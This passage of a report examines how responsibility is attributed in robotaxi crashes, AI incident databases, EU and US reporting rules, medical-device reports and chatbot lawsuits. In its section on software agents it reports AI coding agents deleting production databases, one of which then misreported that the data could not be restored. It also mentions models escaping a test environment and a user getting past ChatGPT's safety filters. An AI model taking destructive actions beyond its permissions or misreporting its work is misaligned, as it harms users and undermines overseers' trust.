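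Even if the car obeyed every limit, a careful driver might have gone slower. Waymo's description gives this some support, since the girl reportedly came from behind a tall SUV, where neither a person nor a camera could easily have seen her. But drivers pass queues of cars every day, and few would slow to 10 mph beside each one. Nobody has published data on how fast attentive people drive past this school at 8:30 in the morning. Such data would be easy to collect and more useful for judging the car's approach than a simulation that starts when the child appears.

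The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account neither confirms nor disputes Waymo's figure of 14 mph.

### A model that includes the approach

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD is meant to represent a "careful and competent" human driver, a phrase close to the wording of British law. Waymo says ReD can model how such a driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts, as well as how the driver reacts to them. ReD also runs without hand-marked scenarios, so an analyst's judgement has one fewer way to affect the result.

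The underlying research is narrower than that description. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) built a simulated driver that predicts what others will do, builds up evidence that its current plan is no longer suitable, and then chooses a new one. They ran it in three situations: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning into the driver's path at an intersection. None involved a pedestrian or a child hidden behind a parked car. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in the first two situations and reserved the third for testing it.

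The model reproduces human failures as well as successes. Most people in a driving simulator crashed when an oncoming car headed toward them at a shallow angle, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs of that situation. It predicted, as people apparently do, that the other car would return to its lane, and it was slow to find a way to avoid the collision. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many possible plans, its crash rate fell to 52%.

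That realism is useful in psychology but complicates decisions about fault. If the reference driver crashes in four runs out of five, a robotaxi that crashes in the same situation looks blameless. With the larger planning capacity, about half of the simulated drivers avoid the crash, so the robotaxi's failure to avoid it needs explaining. Both versions describe an attentive driver, and neither experiment can establish which one should count as competent under the law.

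Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can vary such settings. To apply the model to the Santa Monica crash, they would first have to check it against real drivers near schools. They would also need the car's record of its approach, and would have to start the simulation before the car reached the queue.

### How people imagine alternatives

People who judge crashes without a simulator also imagine what might have happened differently, and they don't treat automated and human drivers alike. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments about crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants paid more attention to the car that was not at fault when it was automated. They were then more inclined to think about how it could have avoided the crash or reduced the damage, and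 they judged its maker more liable than a human driver in the same position or the maker of a human-driven car.

Awad and colleagues found that people blame a machine less than a human when both have erred, which may seem to conflict with the newer experiments. In their stories, the human and the machine shared control of one car, so participants could shift the blame to the human inside. In the newer experiments, the person who erred was in another vehicle, and participants judged whether the automated car should have avoided the harm.

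It is reasonable to ask whether a car that was not at fault could have done more, and NHTSA found the braking defects at Cruise and Zoox this way. But asking this only of automated cars biases the comparison by raising their share of attributed crashes. A company can create a bias in the opposite direction by giving its modelled human driver the robotaxi's approach speed. The remedy for both is to specify the reference driver and the starting moment before looking at the crashes, then use the same ones for both groups.

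## How AI incident databases record who or what was responsible

Cars with automated driving record detailed data, and US companies must report their crashes. For most other AI systems, researchers rely on public databases compiled largely from news stories. The journalist has usually already presented the event as either a fault in a system or something a person did with it. The people or software labelling the event then have to assign a cause based on that account.

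### How an entry is made

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to do so even if they aren't sure that an event qualifies. Editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that they extend as new kinds of cases arrive. According to an editor's account on the database's site, an editor handling a new incident looks for the date of the first harm and the developer of the system, and may link an article about several harms to several incidents.

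Each entry names an alleged developer, deployer and harmed party. In fraud cases, editors often list the scammers as the deployer, so the deployer field can name either a company that released a product or a criminal who used one.

One entry can also stand for many events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed listing reports of a risk without a harmful event separately, as "issues", and grouping repeated, similar harms from the same system as "variants" of one incident. Grouping keeps the database readable, but a chatbot that gave the same bad advice to thousands of people might count as much as a single robotaxi crash.

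The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that depends on software at nearly every step. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's pipeline then works as follows:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm.
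2. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer becomes the event's label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the summary and fills in fields such as the type of harm and who was affected, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
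5. The same model checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

About 1,000 events go through this process each day. The OECD says in one place that this yields around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it yields 30.

The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Investigators rarely finish in four days, so the summary is usually written before they have established who or what was responsible. If the monitor had handled the Cruise crash of October 2023 this way, its entry would probably have described a human driver knocking a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. The fact that the robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian became public weeks later and might have been recorded as a second incident.

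The third source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and has a language model label them. It has covered about 1,600 incidents so far, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a version in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarised the reports and labelled them by type of risk and cause. It then rated the severity of the harm from a structured list that left out the original articles' commentary, because that commentary had led to mistakes. The first step used the reports with their commentary, so a journalist's opinion about who was to blame could influence the label for cause.

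### Which events qualify

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event can therefore count even if the system did not malfunction, and even if it led to harm only through a person's actions.

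CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition in its AI harm framework, which requires that an identifiable entity suffered harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Pollution from a data centre used to train a model could be an incident under the OECD's definition, which includes indirect harm from a system's development, but not under CSET's, because the system's behaviour did not cause the pollution. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* observes that such conflicting definitions make research based on different databases difficult to compare.

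California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, instead lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the state:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
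- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

These categories already contain a judgement about cause, since the first attributes an incident to an outsider's actions and the last to the model's. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary harms from chatbots and image generators fall far below this threshold, so readers will learn almost nothing about them from a count of reports under SB 53.

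### European rules on causation and misuse

The EU AI Act uses the OECD's phrase, defining a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's *Article 73* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident once the provider "has established a causal link" between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is usually due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident.

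This gives the provider more discretion than the US crash-reporting order gives a carmaker. Under the US order, an allegation from any source can be enough for a vehicle to count as "involved". A European provider that honestly concludes that its system probably played no part does not have to report the incident, even if the victim disagrees.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a causal link using a version of the but-for test. An incident or malfunction is causal if "the harm in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The words "in its concrete form" help with one of the problems described earlier. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian whom a van would have hit a second later, the robotaxi still caused the injury in its concrete form. The wording helps less when two vehicles hit a pedestrian at the same moment and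 either impact alone would have caused the same injury.

The Commission's examples of indirect causation all involve a human decision. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, an employer interviews only the candidates that a biased recruitment system has selected. A coder who looked only at the last person to act would label both cases human error, but the Commission counts both as incidents.

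The guidance then sets a limit that could exclude many cases. A provider must consider the system's intended purpose and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but not "wrong, unexpected use" or users' unexpected errors. The count therefore depends on what the provider should have expected. NHTSA made a similar distinction about Autopilot, arguing that a driver's misuse did not rule out a defect if the design made that misuse foreseeable. But NHTSA made the judgement itself, after comparing hundreds of crashes, while under the EU rules the provider makes it first. Once many people have misused a system in the same way, further misuse of that kind is hard to call unexpected, so two identical events a year apart could be classified differently.

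The EU's incident-reporting rules have not yet produced useful statistics. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in late 2025 and does not seem to have published a final version. The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so few if any reports are likely before those dates.

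A separate article of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the duty applied when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, but may not apply to similar incidents in the future.

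### The fields for cause

Once an event is in a database, a person or a program has to label it. The AI Incident Database hosts several sets of labels, which record different things.

The MIT scheme comes closest to a field for responsibility. It has three fields for cause:

| Field | Options | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI, human, other | Who or what is "presented as the main cause" |
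| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other | Whether the outcome was expected "from pursuing a goal" |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, other | Whether the risk arose before or after release |

Its designers wrote these definitions to sort risks described in research papers, where it makes sense to record how an author "presented" a risk. When a model applies them to news stories, the label may record how journalists described the event, which may not match what caused it.

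The options also overlap. Under the definitions on the AI Incident Database, a risk counts as "AI" when it comes from the system's own decisions or actions, "such as generating harmful content", and as "human" when it comes from human actions, such as "improper use of AI systems" or choosing poor training data. Both definitions apply if someone uses a chatbot to write a threat, since the system has generated harmful content and a person has used it improperly. Both also apply if a hiring tool rejects women because its developers trained it on biased records. Most failures of an AI system can be traced to something its developers did or neglected, so anyone classifying an incident needs a rule for how far back to go, and the definitions don't provide one.

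CSET's fields start with the harm. Coders record who suffered it, how serious it was, whether it is clearly linked to the technology, how much human oversight the system had and whether its makers designed it to do harm. Unlike MIT's field for intent, the last field covers only the purpose of the system, not the purpose of whoever used it. The scheme doesn't require coders to pick one main culprit.

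The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme is the most technical of the three. Its coders record what the system was for, what kind of technology it used and which technical failure led to the harm. They mark each answer as "known" if the reports support it, or "potential" if an expert considers it likely. This is a sensible way to handle news stories, which seldom explain why a model failed. It also helps readers tell guesses from findings, as long as anyone who counts the failures keeps the two columns separate.

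In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two of the taxonomies that coders had applied to them. They concluded that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable and that databases should be built to accommodate it. A field with only "AI", "human" and "other" accommodates uncertainty poorly, because coders have to put an incident with two well-established causes under one of them or in "other" with the unclear cases.

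### One incident under three schemes

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and it often did so. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists four bodies that opened formal investigations over such images: the European Commission, Britain's data protection and communications regulators, and Ireland's data protection regulator.

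Two things were necessary for each image. A user had to ask for it, and the system had to lack a safeguard that would have refused. Under the but-for test, both are causes. The labels, however, depend on which one the coder stresses:

| Field | Coder stresses the user's request | Coder stresses the missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| MIT entity | Human | AI |
| MIT intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
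| MIT timing | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment |
| MIT risk domain | Malicious actors and misuse | System safety, failures and limitations |
| CSET: clear link to the technology | Yes | Yes |
| CSET: designed to do harm | No | No |
| Goals, Methods and Failures: known failure | None | None |
| Goals, Methods and Failures: potential failure | Possibly none | Weak filtering of requests or images |

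The two coders can disagree on all four MIT labels even though they agree on every fact. They can disagree on intent because the definition doesn't specify whose goal matters. The user who asked for the image expected to get it, while the company may not have wanted its product to make such images. In practice, most coders would probably choose "post-deployment" for timing and "malicious actors" for domain, since MIT's description of that domain includes creating "humiliating or sexual imagery", but they could easily disagree on the entity label.

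CSET's answers stay the same because each field records a narrower fact. They would change for a "nudifier", an app built to undress people in photographs, because it could count as designed to do harm. Readers could therefore tell the two kinds of product apart by their CSET labels, even though their MIT labels might be identical.

The "known failure" row lists what a coder could establish from news reports alone. These reports can show that Grok made the images, but usually not which part of the system should have stopped it. With an internal account from the company, the coder could reclassify the weak filter from a potential failure to a known one.

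Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Paul, Weiss explains that the ban also covers systems for which producing such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A provider can therefore break the law because of something its users did. Someone looking for such providers in an incident database would need to search beyond incidents with "AI" as the cause, because many relevant incidents may be recorded under "human".

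### How much the shares move

The AI Incident Database displays MIT labels for 988 incidents. A model assigned "AI" to 699 of them, "human" to 281 and "other" to 8. It labelled 416 as intentional and 560 as unintentional.

The overlap in the definitions affects many incidents. The "human" and "other" categories contain only 289 incidents in total, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must be labelled "AI". Some of these may involve systems that someone built to deceive, but many are probably like the Grok case, in which a person wanted the harmful output and the system produced it.

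The split between AI and humans changes a great deal if a coder follows a different rule:

| Rule | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as published | 699 (71%) | 281 (28%) |
| Every intentional incident counts as human | At most 572 (58%) | At least 416 (42%) |
| Half the human incidents count as AI, because a safeguard should have stopped them | 839 (85%) | 141 (14%) |

The half in the last row is an assumption, since nobody has published how many of the 281 involved a weak safeguard. Even so, the human share can plausibly range from about a seventh to more than two fifths for the same events. A third figure, for misuse, comes from the risk domain field, where the model classified 283 incidents (29%) under malicious actors. That is almost the same as the number of "human" incidents, but the two groups may not contain the same cases.

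Newer figures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* show that the proportion of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the proportion caused intentionally. The share attributed to systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. The tracker attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors.

System failures can make up a smaller share of recorded incidents even as their number rises. If a database has 100 incidents one year, 40 of them system failures, and 300 a few years later, 60 of them system failures, the share has dropped from 40% to 20% while the number has grown by half. A falling share therefore doesn't show that AI systems are becoming more reliable. People may well be misusing them more, since cheap tools for making fake video, voices and images have spread since 2022 and now account for about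 half of reported incidents.

Some of the movement between versions may also come from relabelling. The older page listed 35% of incidents as high-risk under the EU AI Act. It gave the same percentage for the 426 incidents from malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200 incidents, roughly 425 of them high-risk. The current high-risk figure from the MIT AI Risk Initiative is 26%, or about 415 incidents if it covers all 1,600 now in the tracker. If so, the tracker gained about 400 incidents while the number of high-risk ones did not rise. It seems unlikely that almost none of the new incidents were high-risk, so the pipeline probably changed the labels on old ones. If it also relabelled causes, part of the trend between versions does not reflect real events.

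### How well coders agree

Only one small study has tested whether these labels are reliable. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and labelled them independently. They then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared labels from eight language models with the agreed labels.

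The study measured agreement on ordered labels, such as severity from low to high, using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people scored 0.31 on the severity of harm, which is conventionally considered only "fair", and 0.56 on the EU risk level, which is "moderate". Four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU risk level before the researchers revised the instructions.

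Results for the causal labels looked much better. Every model beat the human baseline "comfortably", and the researchers called this the easiest of the five tasks, but there are reasons to be cautious about this result.

The models' scores can't be compared directly with the human baseline because the two measure different things. The baseline is how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, while a model's score is how often it agreed with the reviewers' consensus. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 70% of the labels, and the consensus sided with each of them on half of the rest. Each reviewer would then match the consensus 85% of the time. A model that matched it 75% of the time would beat the 70% baseline but still do worse than either reviewer.

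The timing field also makes agreement easy, because 97% of incidents in the wider database are post-deployment. The study scored the labels for entity, intent and timing together, which gave 30 labels for 10 incidents. A model that matched 24 of them would score 80% overall. If it got all 10 timing labels right, it would have matched only 14 of the other 20, or 70%, on the two fields that matter for responsibility. Separate scores for each field would show any such gap.

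Finally, agreement between the reviewers and the models doesn't show that a label is correct. Both read the same news reports and followed the same instructions, and the reviewers were told to use no outside information. If the reports left out a weak safeguard, both would have chosen "human" and missed the safeguard. This problem is harder to solve than choosing a better model. Jang found a similar problem when a model read carmakers' own crash narratives.

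The sample was also very small, as the researchers acknowledge, and they measured the improvement on the same 10 incidents they had used to revise the instructions. They plan a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing. For now, the tracker's labels seem good enough for finding cases to read, but too uncertain to establish whether humans cause, say, 30% or 40% of incidents.

### Why the counts are not rates

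Even if every incident were labeled perfectly, incident counts would not show how often AI systems cause harm, because no measure of total use exists for most of the systems in the AI Incident Database. Aviation, which the database takes as its model, does have such a measure. Deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970 "when normalized for passenger miles".

Dividing one cause by the total seems to avoid this, because a share needs no denominator of miles or users. But it introduces another problem, which is that some causes are more likely to reach the news. If *N* is the number of events with a given cause and *p* is the probability that such an event ends up in the database, then

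share of misuse in the database = *N*₁*p*₁ / (*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂)

where 1 stands for misuse and 2 for system failures. Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse and 400 system failures, and that 12% of the first and 2% of the second reach the database. It will contain 12 cases of misuse and 8 failures. Misuse will make up 60% of the entries but only 20% of the events.

Incidents with a clear culprit are probably more likely to be covered. A deepfake scam is easy to write about because it has a victim who knows about it, an offender and often a police statement. If a credit-scoring model wrongly turns down one applicant in fifty, those people may never learn that a model was involved, and a reporter would need the lender's data to find the pattern. The bias could also run the other way in some cases, since a chatbot's failure makes a better headline than a user ignoring a warning. Nobody seems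 to have measured how much a clear culprit improves the chance of coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a study of the OECD's data, does find that some subjects gain coverage over time while others lose it.

The people who run the databases mostly agree that their data can't be used to calculate incident rates. The AI Incident Database is meant to help developers learn from the failures of similar systems and avoid repeating them. The OECD calls the incidents it records a "subset" of those worldwide and a "useful starting point". The MIT team describes its patterns as "indicative" and warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

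This is a fair defence of the collections themselves. An engineer who wants to know how people get around an image filter can learn from a single well-documented case without knowing how common the method is. The defence is weaker for the pie charts and trend lines that the MIT tracker builds from the same cases, which other people use as statistics. The MIT team notes that the *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have used the tracker to report on trends.

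Using a single label for cause can also limit what people learn from incidents, because an engineer who searches for system failures will miss every weak filter recorded as human misuse. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) partly addresses this with an update that added a diagram of several potential causes for each incident, along with ambiguities in the reports and alternative interpretations. Readers see these when they open an individual incident, but the charts of AI and human causes still use only one label per incident.

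## Use error and misuse in medical AI, chatbots and software agents

The cause given in an incident record often comes from whoever explained the incident first. For medical AI in the United States, that is usually the manufacturer. For chatbots and for software agents that carry out computer tasks by themselves, it may be the company, an angry customer or a journalist. Any of them can attribute the harm to the doctor, user or programmer who relied on the system.

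### Who files medical-device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives several hundred thousand reports a year about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. The agency publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file reports, while doctors and patients can file them voluntarily.

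Many hospital cases reach the database through the manufacturer. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then files its own report, chooses codes for what went wrong with the device and can add its evaluation.

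A serious case is not exempt from reporting because the user was blamed. Under the federal regulation, a device can contribute to a death or injury through user error as well as through a malfunction or poor design. But a company that files a report need not admit that its device contributed, and the FDA warns that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

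### What the reports on AI devices contain

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety problems with healthcare AI, draws on an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. The reports date from 2015 to October 2021 and cover 25 devices. The researchers classed each event as mainly a problem with the device or mainly a problem with its use:

| Main problem | Events | Events that harmed a patient |
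|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13% of device problems) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56% of use problems) |

Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm, but the reporting rules probably explain part of this. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could cause serious harm if it happened again. A harmless use error involves no malfunction, so it usually doesn't have to be reported. The use problems that reach MAUDE are therefore likely to be the more serious ones.

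The 93% is also less informative than it looks, partly because one model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. If all of those concerned device problems, use problems would make up 22% of the remaining 82 reports. Most of the device problems also had little to do with AI. In 203 events, the equipment failed to capture any data, for example because a scan stopped halfway, and only 25 events were mainly due to algorithm errors.

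Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and the researchers relied heavily on the cause the reporter identified. This reliance matters most for a consumer heart monitor in the sample. Five people used it while having heart attacks and got a reading of normal heart rhythm. At least one delayed seeking care. The manufacturer attributed these events to use error because the monitor detects irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and is labelled accordingly. The monitor may have worked as specified, but people with chest pain will predictably take a normal reading as reassurance. A count of device failures leaves out all five events.

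Newer studies have not solved these problems. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices. The AI had possibly contributed in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be as high as 60%, or below 25%, since the 108 were only possible cases. Cohen (2025) describes an assessment of reports on about 950 AI devices, which found the existing system insufficient for judging whether they are safe and effective. A 2026 study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, sorted device problems into 27 top-level categories. One of these covers all software, AI or not, so it can include both a frozen menu and a wrong diagnosis.

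Of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 were involved in 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, according to MedTech Dive. By contrast, algorithm errors made up only about 9% of the 266 reports. The two samples cover different devices and years, but the difference suggests that hospitals and manufacturers report broken equipment more readily than wrong answers.

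### When a clinician accepts a wrong output

Suppose radiologists read scans with the help of software that misses 100 of 1,000 tumours. The radiologists find 70 of those themselves, leaving no record that the software missed them, and the other 30 patients go home undiagnosed. If the manufacturer specified a 10% miss rate, the software has worked as designed, so nobody sees a malfunction to report.

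In the other 30 cases, a radiologist signed the report. The approved instructions for such software commonly make the clinician responsible for the diagnosis. When the tumour is found a year later, the hospital may record a missed diagnosis without mentioning the software, and if someone does file a device report, they can easily attribute the miss to "use error". The software might still be worth having, since the same radiologists might have missed 50 tumours without it, but MAUDE can't show that either.

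Human factors specialists, who study how people use equipment, prefer "use error" to "user error" because poor design often leads to the mistake. In its guidance on use error, the FDA asks manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only for what remains. If a screen shows "no tumour found" as prominently as a confirmed result, telling radiologists in the manual to check for themselves is the weakest remedy.

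IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices, also has a category for misuse, called "abnormal use". It covers deliberate violations of normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably do more to control through interface design. A tired radiologist's trust in a wrong result doesn't meet that definition. Under the standard, a company can't establish abnormal use merely by showing that the user ignored an instruction.

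### Agents that delete things

Companies have explained similar failures by software agents in opposite ways. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a production database (the live data a business runs on) belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit separated development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

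In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

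*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times report, quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has a point, because better access controls would have prevented the outage whatever the tool. But if the newspaper's account is right, a better decision by Kiro would have prevented it too. To show that the tool made no difference, Amazon would have to compare how often Kiro and human engineers with the same access delete a live environment, and its statement includes no such comparison. Amazon does say that it now requires a second person to review access to production systems, which would guard against both kinds of mistake.

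Both databases classify the event in ways that conflict with Amazon's account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) includes the company's denial in its description, but its machine-assigned labels list "AI" as the responsible entity and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk, so a count of labels leaves out the denial. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) calls the event a malfunction that harmed critical infrastructure, which seems overstated because the event affected a spending tracker in one region. It also refers to at least two outages, although Amazon says the report of a second one affecting AWS is false.

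A second dispute, in March 2026, resembles the radiologist's case more closely. Amazon wrote that one of several recent outages of its shopping site happened partly because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed an engineering team's error that its systems had allowed to spread. If the engineer would have acted differently without the advice, that description leaves out one of the causes.

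OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that AWS was not affected. If Amazon is right, the OECD's monitor correctly recorded that AI contributed but misidentified how, and an engineer looking for lessons would study code review instead of outdated documentation.

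### PocketOS and the missing backups

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent hit a problem with its login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. Instead of asking for help, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, which took nine seconds.

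The volume's backups were deleted with it, and a 30-hour outage followed. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* notes that Railway's system had allowed the same command to delete both. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor, Claude and Railway, while many people online blamed Crane (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). All of these explanations can be partly right, because the agent made a reckless choice, it had access to something it should not have been able to delete, and the backups were not separate enough from the volume to survive.

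Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay deletions requested by software, according to Botcrawl. The delay would help against mistakes by programmers as well as by agents. A more cautious model would issue fewer bad commands, but the delay lets users reverse the ones it still issues, so the last actor in a chain is a poor guide to the best fix.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) counts the case as an AI incident and attributes it to the agent's autonomous decision. The entry lists significant data loss but doesn't mention the later recovery or Railway. It also classifies the company under real estate, presumably because the software that wrote the entry relied on the word "rental".

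### A death and a chatbot's terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users.

OpenAI answered in November that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" had at least partly caused the harm, Futurism reported. The company argued that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according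 to OpenAI, he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the teen had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the teen had mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times. The chatbot's count alone doesn't show encouragement, because offers of help also mention suicide. OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as involving self-harm, which is a more informative figure.

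OpenAI itself had also written in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). After the lawsuit, it added parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes for cases where signs of risk build up gradually.

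The OECD's definition includes indirect harm, so it could cover this death even if the dispute is unresolved. In a single field for cause, a coder who accepted OpenAI's answer would probably enter "human", and one who accepted the complaint would enter "AI". Neither document is a court finding. According to OpenAI, a California court has since coordinated a number of such cases into one proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company in October 2026.

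### When misuse is also a system failure

Developers have good reasons to separate misuse from malfunction. The two need different repairs, since retraining Kiro would not correct an engineer's permissions. General-purpose tools also have many uses that nobody can fully control, and a company held responsible for all of them might restrict its product until it was barely useful. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide, for example, would fail people looking for help. Some users also disguise a harmful request by splitting it into innocent-looking questions across several accounts, and no reasonable filter may be able to recognise it.

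The argument is much weaker when the company could foresee the misuse and the product was meant to prevent it. OpenAI's claim of "unforeseeable use" is hard to reconcile with its claim that the use broke its terms, because a company that forbids something has usually foreseen it. ChatGPT had safety filters, and OpenAI's software could recognise messages about self-harm. If the software flagged them during the conversations, OpenAI had a chance to intervene. The earlier history that OpenAI cites bears on the separate question of whether a different response would have saved him.

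A warning about a particular person makes misuse even easier to foresee. In another lawsuit, a woman identified as Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the user's account. If that is true, calling what he did next misuse would be accurate but would leave out the company's failure to act on the warning.

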